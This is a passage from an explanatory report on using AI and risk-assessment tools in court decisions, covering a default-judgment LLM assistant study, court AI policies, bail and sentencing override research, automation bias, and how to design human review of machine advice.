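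Requiring a judge and an AI together to do as well as the better of the two alone is a demanding standard. The combination can be less accurate than the AI alone and still be more accurate than the unaided judge, which is what courts have now. A court may also want a person in charge for reasons other than accuracy, such as a defendant's right to put his case to a judge. But if the AI alone would make fewer errors, the court is accepting extra errors to keep a person in charge, and it should find out how many.

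A later experiment used real court files from default judgment cases, in which a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant hasn't responded. Defendants respond in fewer than 9% of debt collection cases in California courts, so the court's own review may be the only check on the claim. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues first audited 100 judgments that a California court had granted to companies that buy old debts. Four cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as an expired time limit. Four should have ended in a smaller judgment, and 37 contained errors that the company should have corrected before judgment.

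The researchers, most of them at Stanford, then built the Default Assistant. It checks seven requirements, including whether the evidence supports the balance claimed and whether the company can show that it owns the debt. For each requirement, the software retrieves relevant pages and has an LLM, GPT-4.1, copy out the relevant quotes and tables. It looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then marks the requirement as satisfied or not satisfied, with an explanation that links to the passages. This guards against invented quotations, but the model can still misread a real one, and the software may not retrieve the right page.

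Sixty-six law students tested the tool. After 80 minutes of training, they had up to ten minutes to review each case, and only a randomly chosen group saw the tool's recommendations. Three research assistants had independently annotated each file, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. On average, students who saw the recommendations were about 93% accurate, compared with about 88% for the others, a difference of 4.9 percentage points. They also spent 12.6 seconds less on each requirement, or about a quarter less time.

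A clerk who approved everything would also have scored about 93%. Each group made 217 case reviews covering seven requirements, or 1,519 judgements, and only 105 of these concerned a real defect.

Missed defects and mistaken objections therefore need to be counted separately. The study's figures for each requirement imply that the unaided students found 81 of the 105 defects and the assisted students found 87. Objections to sound paperwork changed much more, falling from roughly 150 to 85. Most of the gain in accuracy came from students objecting less often when nothing was wrong.

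The court had the opposite problem. In a random sample of 100 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found major defects in six, but the court had rejected none for failing the requirements in the audit. A tool that reassures nervous students may do little for staff who rarely object, or it may help staff more than students because staff miss more defects to begin with. This experiment can't show which.

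The assisted students scored only slightly higher than the tool alone, averaging 93.1% against 92.6% over the seven requirements, and the researchers report no significance test for that difference. Still, the tool was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually made results worse in that situation. The links to the evidence may have prevented that here, but testing this would have required another group that saw the recommendations without the links.

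The students were also new to the work, while court staff may have handled hundreds of these cases. Staff have as little as four minutes per case, and they don't normally use the checklist that both groups of students had. When a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. The session lasted four hours, which is too short to show whether people stop checking after months of mostly correct recommendations. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court to look for such effects.

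They also tested the tool alone for bias by changing defendants' names in 155 cases to names associated with different races and genders. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. This is reassuring about names, but the test left addresses and spending patterns unchanged, and those can also be associated with race.

### Four tests for handing over a task

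The Default Assistant saved the most time where checking its answer was faster than finding it. Finding a date of last payment can mean reading through dozens of pages, while confirming one takes a click and a glance. Students saved 30% or more of their time on requirements like this, but only 19% on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning to verify. If checking an output takes as long as doing the work, a busy reviewer will skip some checks.

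The tool may also save too little time. At the assisted students' average pace, the seven requirements take a little over four minutes, compared with nearly six minutes unaided. Experienced staff are probably faster, but a court that allows four minutes per case would be relying on that extra speed.

The court should also ask whether the decision-maker knows anything relevant that is not in the file. If she does, the tool should supply one input to the decision, and she should combine it with what she knows. If she does not, her departures from the tool's advice are more likely to add noise.

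A measurable right answer lets the court find out how often the tool is wrong before relying on it.

Finally, an error matters less if someone can undo it. The person it harms must be able to find out about it and act in time, so a formal right of appeal may not be enough.

The three decisions in the next table come out very differently.

| Test | Default judgment | Bail decision | Credibility finding |
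|---|---|---|---|
| Is checking faster than doing the work? | Yes for dates and amounts, less so for who owns the debt | Yes for the facts behind a score, no for the score itself | No, because the judge has to weigh the testimony again |
| Does the decision-maker have private information? | Little, since the defendant is usually absent | Often, such as the reason for a missed hearing | A great deal, since she has heard and questioned the witness |
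| Is there a measurable right answer? | Mostly: annotators agreed 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the requirement | Partly, because the outcome is visible only for people who go free | Rarely, unless a recording or confession turns up |
| Can an error be undone? | In law, yes, but the debtor may not notice until deductions from wages begin | A review can end the detention but can't give back the days or a lost job | With difficulty, because appeal courts seldom disturb a trial judge's view of a witness |

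For default judgments, the tool can reasonably make a recommendation on each requirement. This comes close to recommending the outcome, because failing any one requirement bars judgment. A wrong approval is harder to undo than a wrong objection, since the debtor may lose part of his wages, whereas the company only has to amend its filing. The court should therefore tolerate some false alarms and have staff check most carefully the requirements that the tool has marked as satisfied. A list of red flags encourages staff to focus on the other requirements instead.

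In a bail case, a tool could reasonably score one factor, such as the chance of a missed hearing, provided that the judge asks about the facts behind the score. When a judge is assessing a witness's credibility, a tool could usefully find two statements by the witness and put them side by side. It should not score the witness's honesty, because the judge could not check the score and the court could not measure how often such scores were wrong.

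### Tools that pass difficult cases to a person

These tests apply to kinds of decision, but cases of the same kind also vary in difficulty. In the last division of labour in the first table, the tool decides routine cases and passes on the rest. This depends on sorting the cases well.

In the simplest design, the software passes on any case in which its estimated chance of being right falls below a set level, say 90%. But the person may do no better on those cases, since some are hard for everyone. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed in *Predict Responsibly*, takes account of the person's errors too. Developers train the software on past cases for which they have both the correct answer and a person's decision. From these it estimates two quantities for a new case *x*: the tool's chance of error, *T*(*x*), and the person's, *P*(*x*). If *c* is the cost of the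 person's time, on the same scale as the errors, the software passes the case on when

*T*(*x*) > *P*(*x*) + *c*

Suppose an agency has 1,000 files, of which 800 are routine and 200 are unusual. The tool gets 2% of the routine files wrong, and an official gets 5% wrong. On the unusual files, the tool gets 20% wrong and the official 8%.

| Arrangement | Errors in routine files | Errors in unusual files | Total |
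|---|---|---|---|
| Tool decides everything | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Official decides everything | 40 | 16 | 56 |
| Tool passes on all the unusual files | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Tool recognises and passes on only half of them | 16 | 28 | 44 |

The tool and the official make the same number of errors when each works alone, and dividing the work well removes 24 of them. The last row shows what happens when the tool doesn't recognise that a case is unusual. Calling in a person when models disagree won't always help, since all six LLMs in Arbel and Hoffman's experiment missed the same five contracts.

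Private information causes a similar problem. Software that receives only the PSA's nine facts would have no basis for referring the case of the man who was in hospital to a person. A party should therefore be able to have a case referred to a person on request.

Developers also need correct answers for the training cases. If they use past rulings instead, the software will learn to predict which official followed the usual practice. The official's error rate may also change once she stops seeing routine files. In the speech summarised by the Supreme Court of Singapore, Menon named fading skills as one of the risks of working with AI. If the official's error rate on the unusual files rose from 8% to 20%, splitting the work would be no more accurate than using the tool alone.

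### Where courts draw the line

Most published court policies forbid judges to delegate the decision. They differ far more about the tasks in the middle of the first table.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. The judiciary will adopt AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. Legal Cheek reports that the statement bars AI from deciding the outcome of a case or replacing the judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. The judge responsible must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work, and a single steering group oversees pilots and new tools.

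Those words clearly rule out an automated judge, but it is arguable whether they rule out a recommendation. A judge who reads a suggested award, considers it and adopts it could say that she had reviewed the output and made the decision herself. The judiciary's separate guidance is more specific about tasks. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, it suggests that AI may help with summaries and administration but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) also covers clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff, who may do much of the work that a judge later reviews.

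In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* recommends that the state's courts prohibit AI for judicial decision-making but not for supportive uses. Victoria's Supreme Court told the commission that it had no plans for such guidelines and expected to resolve many of the issues case by case. The commission compared rules from other places, some of which appear here:

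| Place | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Secondary legal research, if the judge verifies it | Formulating reasons, analysing evidence in preparation for them, and editing or proofreading judgments |
| South Carolina | Drafting orders and opinions with direct human oversight and approval | Drafting them without it |
| Brazil | Support for decisions under human supervision | Final decisions without a judge |
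| Kerala, India | No use that substitutes for decision-making or legal reasoning | Arriving at any finding, relief, order or judgment |
| The Vatican | No use that takes over the magistrate's reserved tasks | Interpreting the law and assessing facts and evidence |

Judges in South Carolina may use AI to draft opinions, while judges in New South Wales may not use it even to proofread them. The New South Wales rule is hard to explain by AI's influence on the outcome alone, since proofreading affects the outcome less than research does. Confidentiality may be part of the reason. The Canadian Judicial Council has warned judges about uploading draft judgments to free editing sites, although confidentiality would not justify banning a secure tool.

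The New South Wales rules are also limited to generative AI, so they would not stop a court from using a points-based risk score. A policy organised by task would cover both kinds of software. It would also be easier to apply to a new product, because the court would only need to ask what the product does.

### The case for letting AI decide more

The most prominent judicial case for going further is Sir Geoffrey Vos's *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), which argues that economics will inevitably lead courts to use machines to inform or direct routine decisions. Vos expects dedicated programs to decide many routine cases as reliably as judges, at first only with the parties' agreement. He suggests personal injury damages as an early candidate. Le Club des Juristes, a French group, regards setting these damages as largely a calculation once a machine has access to the relevant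 awards.

Vos's argument starts with litigants who can't afford the present system or wait for it. In his August lecture in Sydney, he said people may prefer a decision in minutes at little or no cost to one from a judge after months or years. He noted that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them reportedly without human intervention. He also objected to double standards, arguing that humans are biased and make mistakes too, and that a lawyer who files an invented citation is at fault whether it came from a pupil or a chatbot.

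An early example is the AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association announced in December 2025 for small construction disputes argued on documents alone. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning. Vos sees no objection in principle to competent commercial parties agreeing to this. These disputes do well on two of the four tests, because the file contains all the evidence and money can be repaid if an award is wrong. We do not yet know whether the arbitrator can check a draft award faster than she could write one.

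He would not impose machine decisions on people who have not consented. He thinks an AI can probably never be the independent and impartial tribunal that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, though he acknowledges that others disagree. A court ruling also differs from an official's calculation of a pension because it is a person's last chance to challenge what the state has decided about them. He adds that most countries have not yet built the necessary models or tested them for reliability and bias.

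Sharp answers the economic part of this case in her lecture. Rozenberg reports her warning that if courts design, buy and evaluate AI mainly to save time, managers' aims will come before the judiciary's constitutional role. For example, a model optimised for speed and settlement may give too little weight to a public hearing. She expects courts to drift from standard prompts and summaries to standard risk scores and eventually standard outcomes, without anyone deciding to hand the cases over to AI.

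Vos concedes much of this. He finds it hardest to draw the line between decisions that machines make and decisions that they assist, because AI can produce advice much faster than a judge can check it. He predicts that time and cost will push a judge who receives 1,000 machine recommendations into approving them. Requiring judges to review every output does not remove that pressure unless the court also limits how many outputs each judge receives.

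Consent is weaker protection than it appears. A claimant who can have an answer from a machine today or from a judge in two years may choose the machine only because the court is slow, which gives the court less reason to become faster. Consent also doesn't protect the typical defendant in a debt case, who never responds to the claim and so can't agree to a machine decision or ask for a human one. If courts took Vos's condition literally, the high-volume cases where automation would save the most staff time would be among the last they could automate.

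## How decision-makers follow, ignore and override machine advice

Most courts that use a tool let decision-makers depart from its advice, so the results depend on how decision-makers use that freedom. The longest records come from American courts that gave judges risk scores as advice, and those judges often departed from it.

### Kentucky: an effect that faded

Kentucky has used algorithms in bail decisions since the 1970s, and a 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used data on more than one million criminal cases to study the law's effects. After it took effect, judges set noticeably different bail terms, but only slightly more defendants went free before trial. More defendants also missed court or committed new offences.

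The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges were going back to their earlier habits. Overall releases rose only slightly, probably because many of the people who got easier terms would otherwise have paid their bail and gone home.

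The law gave judges a recommendation as well as a score, and the recommendation itself affected their decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the predictions judges received stayed the same but the recommendations changed. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright thinks this happened because judges would take less of the blame if a defendant they released on official advice reoffended.

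Albright also found that judges overrode the recommended default in favour of harsher conditions more often for black defendants than for comparable white ones (summarised in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). Stevenson, by contrast, found that risk assessment had no effect on racial disparities. They could both be right if the recommendations alone would have narrowed the gap and the overrides widened it again. Either way, a court that checks only the tool's scores for racial bias will miss bias in the overrides.

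### Virginia: which defendants the judges favoured

Virginia adopted risk assessment for sentencing statewide in 2002 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined reforms in Virginia and one other state in *Roadblock to Reform*, a brief for the American Constitution Society. They concluded that many judges ignored the recommendations and that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates.

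Their fuller study of Virginia, published in 2024, found that the scores did influence sentences. According to Lee and colleagues, high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The designers had hoped the tool would make the public safer, but it did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges also tended to depart from the advice in favour of defendants who were married or had jobs, while black defendants received longer sentences than the advice implied. They suspect bias against an out-group, though a defendant's race may also be correlated with facts missing from the data.

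The leniency towards young people shows why an override at sentencing isn't always a mistake. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many judges also regard a 19-year-old as less to blame than a 40-year-old. A judge may accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation, because the score measures only one of the things she must weigh.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice to keep someone out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning particular people that the score didn't capture, the simulation understates the extra crime.

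### The arithmetic of overrides

For a yes-or-no decision with one right answer, every override either corrects an error or creates one. Suppose the decision-maker overrides a share *q* of the recommendations, and a share *p* of those overrides corrects an error. The share of right decisions then changes by

*qp* − *q*(1 − *p*) = *q*(2*p* − 1)

Overrides therefore improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct an error. The table shows an example in which a tool is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and a judge overrides 150 of its recommendations.

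| How she picks her overrides | Errors corrected | Errors created | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides, for comparison | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| At random | 30 | 120 | 710 |
| With some skill | 60 | 90 | 770 |
| At the break-even point | 75 | 75 | 800 |
| With more skill | 100 | 50 | 850 |

The judge in the third row spots errors better than chance, since 40% of her overrides correct one, compared with 20% if she had picked decisions to override at random. Her overrides still result in 30 fewer right decisions than the tool alone would have made.

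She overrides 30% of the wrong recommendations (60 of 200) and about 11% of the right ones (90 of 800), so she is nearly three times as likely to override a wrong one. But there are four times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so she would need to be more than four times as likely to override a wrong one for her overrides to improve accuracy. The more accurate the tool is, the harder it is for a person to improve on it by overriding. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, she would need to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one.

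The formula counts all errors equally, but a judge may not. Suppose she thinks jailing someone who would have attended court and not offended is three times as bad as releasing someone who misses court or offends. Overriding recommendations to detain then does more good than harm if more than a quarter of the people she releases attend court and don't offend. Overriding recommendations to release does more good than harm only if more than three-quarters of the people she jails would have missed court or offended.

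Nobody can read *p* off a court's records, however, because of the problem of selective labels.

### Bail overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. For each case, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A new-arrest score of 6 produced a recommendation to detain, which happened in about 16% of cases.

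Judges paid some attention to the recommendation. The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain. But judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

Some of these overrides may have been unintentional. The researchers counted a defendant as detained if he stayed in jail because he couldn't pay bail, so a judge who set an amount she thought he could afford might appear to have overridden a recommendation to release him.

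#### How the comparison works

A judge may depart from an algorithm simply because she is more lenient or more severe than its designers, so a departure alone doesn't show how well she predicts. To remove that difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If more of the people she released missed court or were arrested again than under the algorithm, her ranking of defendants was worse than the algorithm's.

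Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. They relied on the court's rota, which gives judges who work similar shifts a similar mix of defendants. Among defendants with low scores, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of those released who got into trouble, then extended the line to the point where every defendant would go free. They repeated this for different score cut-offs and adjusted the results for chance, since some judges had decided at most a few hundred cases.

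#### What they found

On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society hardly changed the result.

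They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, but this estimate is less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 points. The court released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% got into trouble, and the researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if everyone had been released. If these figures are right, only about 9% of the defendants kept in jail would have got into trouble if released, which would make them safer than the people whom judges released. But the 14.7% could be two points too low, and the figure for jailed defendants would then be about 20%. Releasing everyone would also have increased the number of defendants who got into trouble, even if it lowered the rate.

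The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and this does not seem to be luck. Among the 54 judges with enough cases to split in two, performance in the earlier half of their cases predicted performance in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise.

The better judges overrode about as often as the others, at similar points on the risk scale and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were better. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only clear result among several background characteristics, so it could be a coincidence.

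The two groups seem to have differed in how they used private information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs that a pretrial officer had noted in the report. They also overreacted when one of their defendants was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, jailing more low-risk people in later cases with no detectable improvement in results. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

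Judges in this city had little chance to learn from the defendant. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. A prosecutor was almost never present. The man who missed court because he was in hospital would have had no real opportunity to say so. Fuller hearings might lead to more useful overrides, or to more judges being swayed by demeanour. The comparison also depends on the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the Dane County trial, the PSA's recommendations were less accurate than the judges' own decisions.

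### Evidence that people follow wrong advice

These studies mostly show judges rejecting advice. The evidence for over-reliance comes largely from experiments and from other kinds of work.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment on risk scores predicted more accurately when they saw an algorithm's recommendation, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. The participants must therefore have rejected some good advice. The recommendations also affected predictions about high-risk defendants differently depending on the defendant's race.

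Another of their experiments, described by Lee and colleagues, found that a risk score can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations. A judge who sees "5 of 6" may start to treat bail as mainly a question of danger and think less about the job the defendant will lose in jail. Even a perfectly accurate score could distort her decision in this way.

Sele and Chugunova provide more direct evidence that reviewers can fail when they are most needed. According to Lee and colleagues, their study found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. In an invented example, a reviewer overrides 10% of 800 right recommendations but only 5% of 200 wrong ones. She creates 80 errors and corrects 10, so the number of right decisions falls from 800 to 730. She would have done better by overriding the same number of recommendations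 at random.

In a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, described by Lee and colleagues, child welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow a tool when it displayed an incorrect risk score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Cheng and colleagues studied hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a similar tool to decide which reports to investigate. The staff's judgement reduced the gap between investigation rates for black and white children to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced.

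Lee and colleagues' own experiment suggests that a score can have almost no effect on experts' decisions. Admissions officers at a selective American university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The two models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the scale. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score. But the university had told officers to use the scores only as a rough signal, and they also had essays and reference letters. An official who receives a formal recommendation and little other information may respond quite differently.

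### Why people defer or refuse

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists causes of automation bias that psychologists have proposed, including tiredness, workload, task difficulty, poor training, screen design and whether people have to answer for the outcome.

Workload is the most obvious reason people follow machine advice, since checking it takes time, but hurried judges don't always defer to it. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city spent very little time on each case and still overrode nearly one recommendation in five. A judge in a hurry does whatever takes least effort, and if she has set bail for twenty years, that may be following her old habits rather than the machine's advice. A new official without such habits is more likely to rely on the tool. This may partly explain why the effect faded in Kentucky.

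Fear of blame can push a judge towards either detention or release, depending on the recommendation. If she releases a man against a recommendation to detain him, she will look responsible if he commits a crime, whereas if she jails a harmless man she will probably never hear about her mistake. Overriding a recommendation to detain is therefore risky for her, whatever she thinks of the evidence. A recommendation to release gives her some protection from blame, which is how Albright explains the Kentucky results. In both situations the judge may have read the file carefully and missed nothing, so better training in spotting errors would not change her decision.

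Machine advice can also seem more objective than a colleague's opinion. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Other experiments found that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake trust it too little, even when it is still better than the available person. Bail judges are likely to see far more of a tool's mistakes about defendants it rated as safe, who may come back on a new charge, than about defendants it wrongly rated as dangerous, who sit in jail and cannot prove it wrong. Over time, this could make judges distrust recommendations to release more than recommendations to detain.

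The decline in skills that Menon warned about happens more slowly. The European Parliament raised the same concern in an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote. The court studies contain little about it. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia used the advice less over time, so they presumably kept using their own skills.

### Do judges rely too much on the machine?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on machine advice. They point to the frequent overrides, the lack of any significant effect on error rates in the Dane County trial, and the declining influence of the advice in Virginia. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a recidivism tool, criticises many researchers for assuming uncritical reliance without any empirical basis.

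Laux and Ruschemeier treat automation bias as an established problem, citing studies from medicine, the military, hiring, national security and public administration. These fields do not include the criminal courts, where the decision-maker has legal training, high status and usually a settled way of working before the tool arrives. The two sides are therefore partly describing different groups of decision-makers.

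They also measure different things. Frequent overrides show that judges don't do whatever the machine recommends, but they don't rule out automation bias, which concerns wrong advice in particular. The judge in the third row of the table overrides 150 recommendations, 90 of them needlessly, and still follows 140 of the tool's 200 wrong ones. If the files in those 140 cases contained evidence against the recommendation, she over-relied on the tool each time. To test for automation bias, researchers would have to find wrong recommendations, check what evidence the judge had, and count how often she followed them anyway. The child welfare study came close to doing this, but the Kentucky, Virginia and mid-Atlantic studies measured other things.

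Averages can also hide a recommendation's influence on a small group of cases. Suppose one bail case in ten is marginal, and a lenient recommendation raises the share of lenient decisions in those cases from 50% to 68%. Across all cases, the share rises by less than two points, which is easy to overlook in a state's statistics. This is one way to reconcile Albright's large effect with the modest overall changes in Kentucky.

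The overall effects may also not be small. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 studies in which risk assessment was associated with lower incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). They call this a small reduction, but if half of a court's defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, it would lower that share to 39%. The stronger reason for doubt is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

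Override records also miss some of what people do in response to a tool. Lee and colleagues cite Brayne and Christin's fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court, where staff resisted the tools or moved their discretion to less visible parts of the process. In the mid-Atlantic city, a pretrial officer recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8% of cases before the judge decided, nearly always towards detention. When the judge agreed, the data recorded an override of the algorithm, although she may have been following the officer's recommendation.

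The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that American judges automatically obey simple risk scores. It cannot support the general claim that legal decision-makers don't over-rely on machines. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi accept that the high-quality studies cover only a few tools in a few, mostly American, settings, and they call for longer studies of how overrides change over time.

The only psychological bias the European Union's AI Act names is automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against it can lead people to discount the machine's output too much, and that the Act may give developers a reason to prefer this error. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, where most judges already did worse than the algorithm, a general warning to be more sceptical of it could easily have made decisions even worse.

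### From scores to generated text

These results should not reassure a court that is introducing an LLM. A judge who disagrees with a risk score can order something else as quickly as agreeing with it, in a few seconds, but one who disagrees with a twelve-page draft ruling must find where its reasoning goes wrong and then rewrite it, perhaps for several hours. Because of that extra work, judges with the same amount of doubt will depart from a draft less often than from a score.

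Bail judges also had their own view of how dangerous a defendant was, often based on thousands of earlier cases. A judge who asks an LLM about an unfamiliar area of law may have no view of her own to compare with the answer. Following an official risk score also offers a judge some protection from blame if the outcome is bad, but a judge who signs a ruling that cites an invented case is likely to be blamed for it. That gives her a strong reason to check the citations and a much weaker one to check whether the draft left out the losing party's best argument, since few readers would notice the omission.

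The closest evidence so far is the default judgment experiment, in which an LLM's recommendations did not make law students less vigilant overall. But each recommendation answered a narrow question and linked to the evidence, so it was far easier to check than a complete draft would be.

Overrides of generated text are also harder to count. The bail research could compare a recommendation to release with an order to detain, but a judge who changes three paragraphs of a draft and keeps the outcome may have corrected a serious legal error or only improved the style. To find out which, a court would have to compare the draft with the final ruling and have someone judge the purpose of each change.

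## Designing the step at which a person reviews the advice

Once a court has chosen the tool's task, it has to decide when the judge sees the output, what the screen shows her, how much work she must do before she can accept the output, and what she must do to depart from it. The court also has to give her enough time to review the output.

### Advice before or after a provisional decision

Public agencies usually show the official the machine's assessment first and then ask her to confirm or change it. She doesn't have to form her own view, so the assessment can anchor her judgement. If she records a provisional decision before seeing the assessment, at least that decision is made without its influence.

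*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on the order in which people judge a case and see an AI's advice. The experiments imitated RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. In the first, 150 lay people from Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high, and so did a supposed AI. The AI's rating matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and the rest gave their own first.

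In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the wrong rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. The people who judged first then saw the rating and could confirm or change it as their final verdict, and only 43.2% of them were right at that point. In the other group, 34.2% were right when they confirmed or changed the rating. The difference between the two groups at this step could easily be due to chance.

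At least 17 of the 74 people who judged first must therefore have given up a right answer. Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up with the AI's rating, so few simply obeyed it. With three ratings to choose from, the other 67 who were wrong must have picked "medium", which lies between the rating that the clear testimony supported and the AI's mistaken one.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated the probability of guilt in nine cases from 0 to 100, and the AI was wrong in three of them. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average of 18, and those who saw it first gave 28. When the testimony pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. Once both groups had seen the wrong ratings, they again did about equally badly, with 31.3% and 29.5% getting all three cases right.

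Judging first therefore protected people's provisional judgement from the advice but did little to protect their final one. Agudo and colleagues report a more encouraging result from one of Green and Chen's 2019 studies, in which people who predicted both before and after seeing a risk score were more accurate than people who saw the score first. None of the participants in these experiments worked in the courts, and a trained judge may be less likely to abandon a sound judgement.

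A reviewer may also hold on to her own first answer when it is unsound. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%, after controlling for which answer was right. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people.

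A provisional decision is still worth recording, because it shows what the judge thought before the tool could influence her. The court can then count how often the advice changes her mind. Agudo and colleagues would go further and use the AI only as a second opinion, with an outside auditor or committee examining any disagreement. That review would catch errors only when the judge and the tool disagree.

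Recording a provisional decision before seeing the tool's score takes about a minute per case. If provisional decisions match the tool almost perfectly, judges have probably seen the score elsewhere, perhaps in a clerk's note. The court is paying for unused advice if final decisions never differ from provisional ones.

### What the screen shows

An official who sees only a risk score has to guess what it means. In evaluations that Agudo and colleagues cite, only about 18% of the prisoners whom RisCanvi rated as high risk went on to reoffend. That doesn't make the ratings wrong, because a high-risk group can consist mostly of people who never reoffend. But an official who reads "high" as "will probably reoffend" has misunderstood the rating, and RisCanvi doesn't display the figure. A line such as "18 of every 100 people with this rating reoffended" would be easy to add and would correct the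 misunderstanding, although these experiments did not test one.

Showing a range would let the reviewer see how much the score depends on the developers' choices. In the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, the two models' scores for the same applicant differed by an average of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. A court with two such models could show "5 to 7" instead of choosing one number. The experiment did not test this display, because officers saw a single score with no sign of uncertainty. Applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could be due to chance. But the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so the higher score could still have raised their likelihood of admission by a quarter relative to that rate.

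*First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing people a model's confidence helped them decide when to trust its estimates. A stated confidence helps only if it is accurate, so the court would first have to check that outputs marked "90% sure" are right about 90% of the time.

#### When reasons help

In many experiments, giving reasons for a recommendation left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of accepting the answer. If following the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked.

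In five studies that tested this, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest maze, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance because tracing a line was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help in the medium maze because people had to follow them square by square. Paying people more for right answers also reduced over-reliance.

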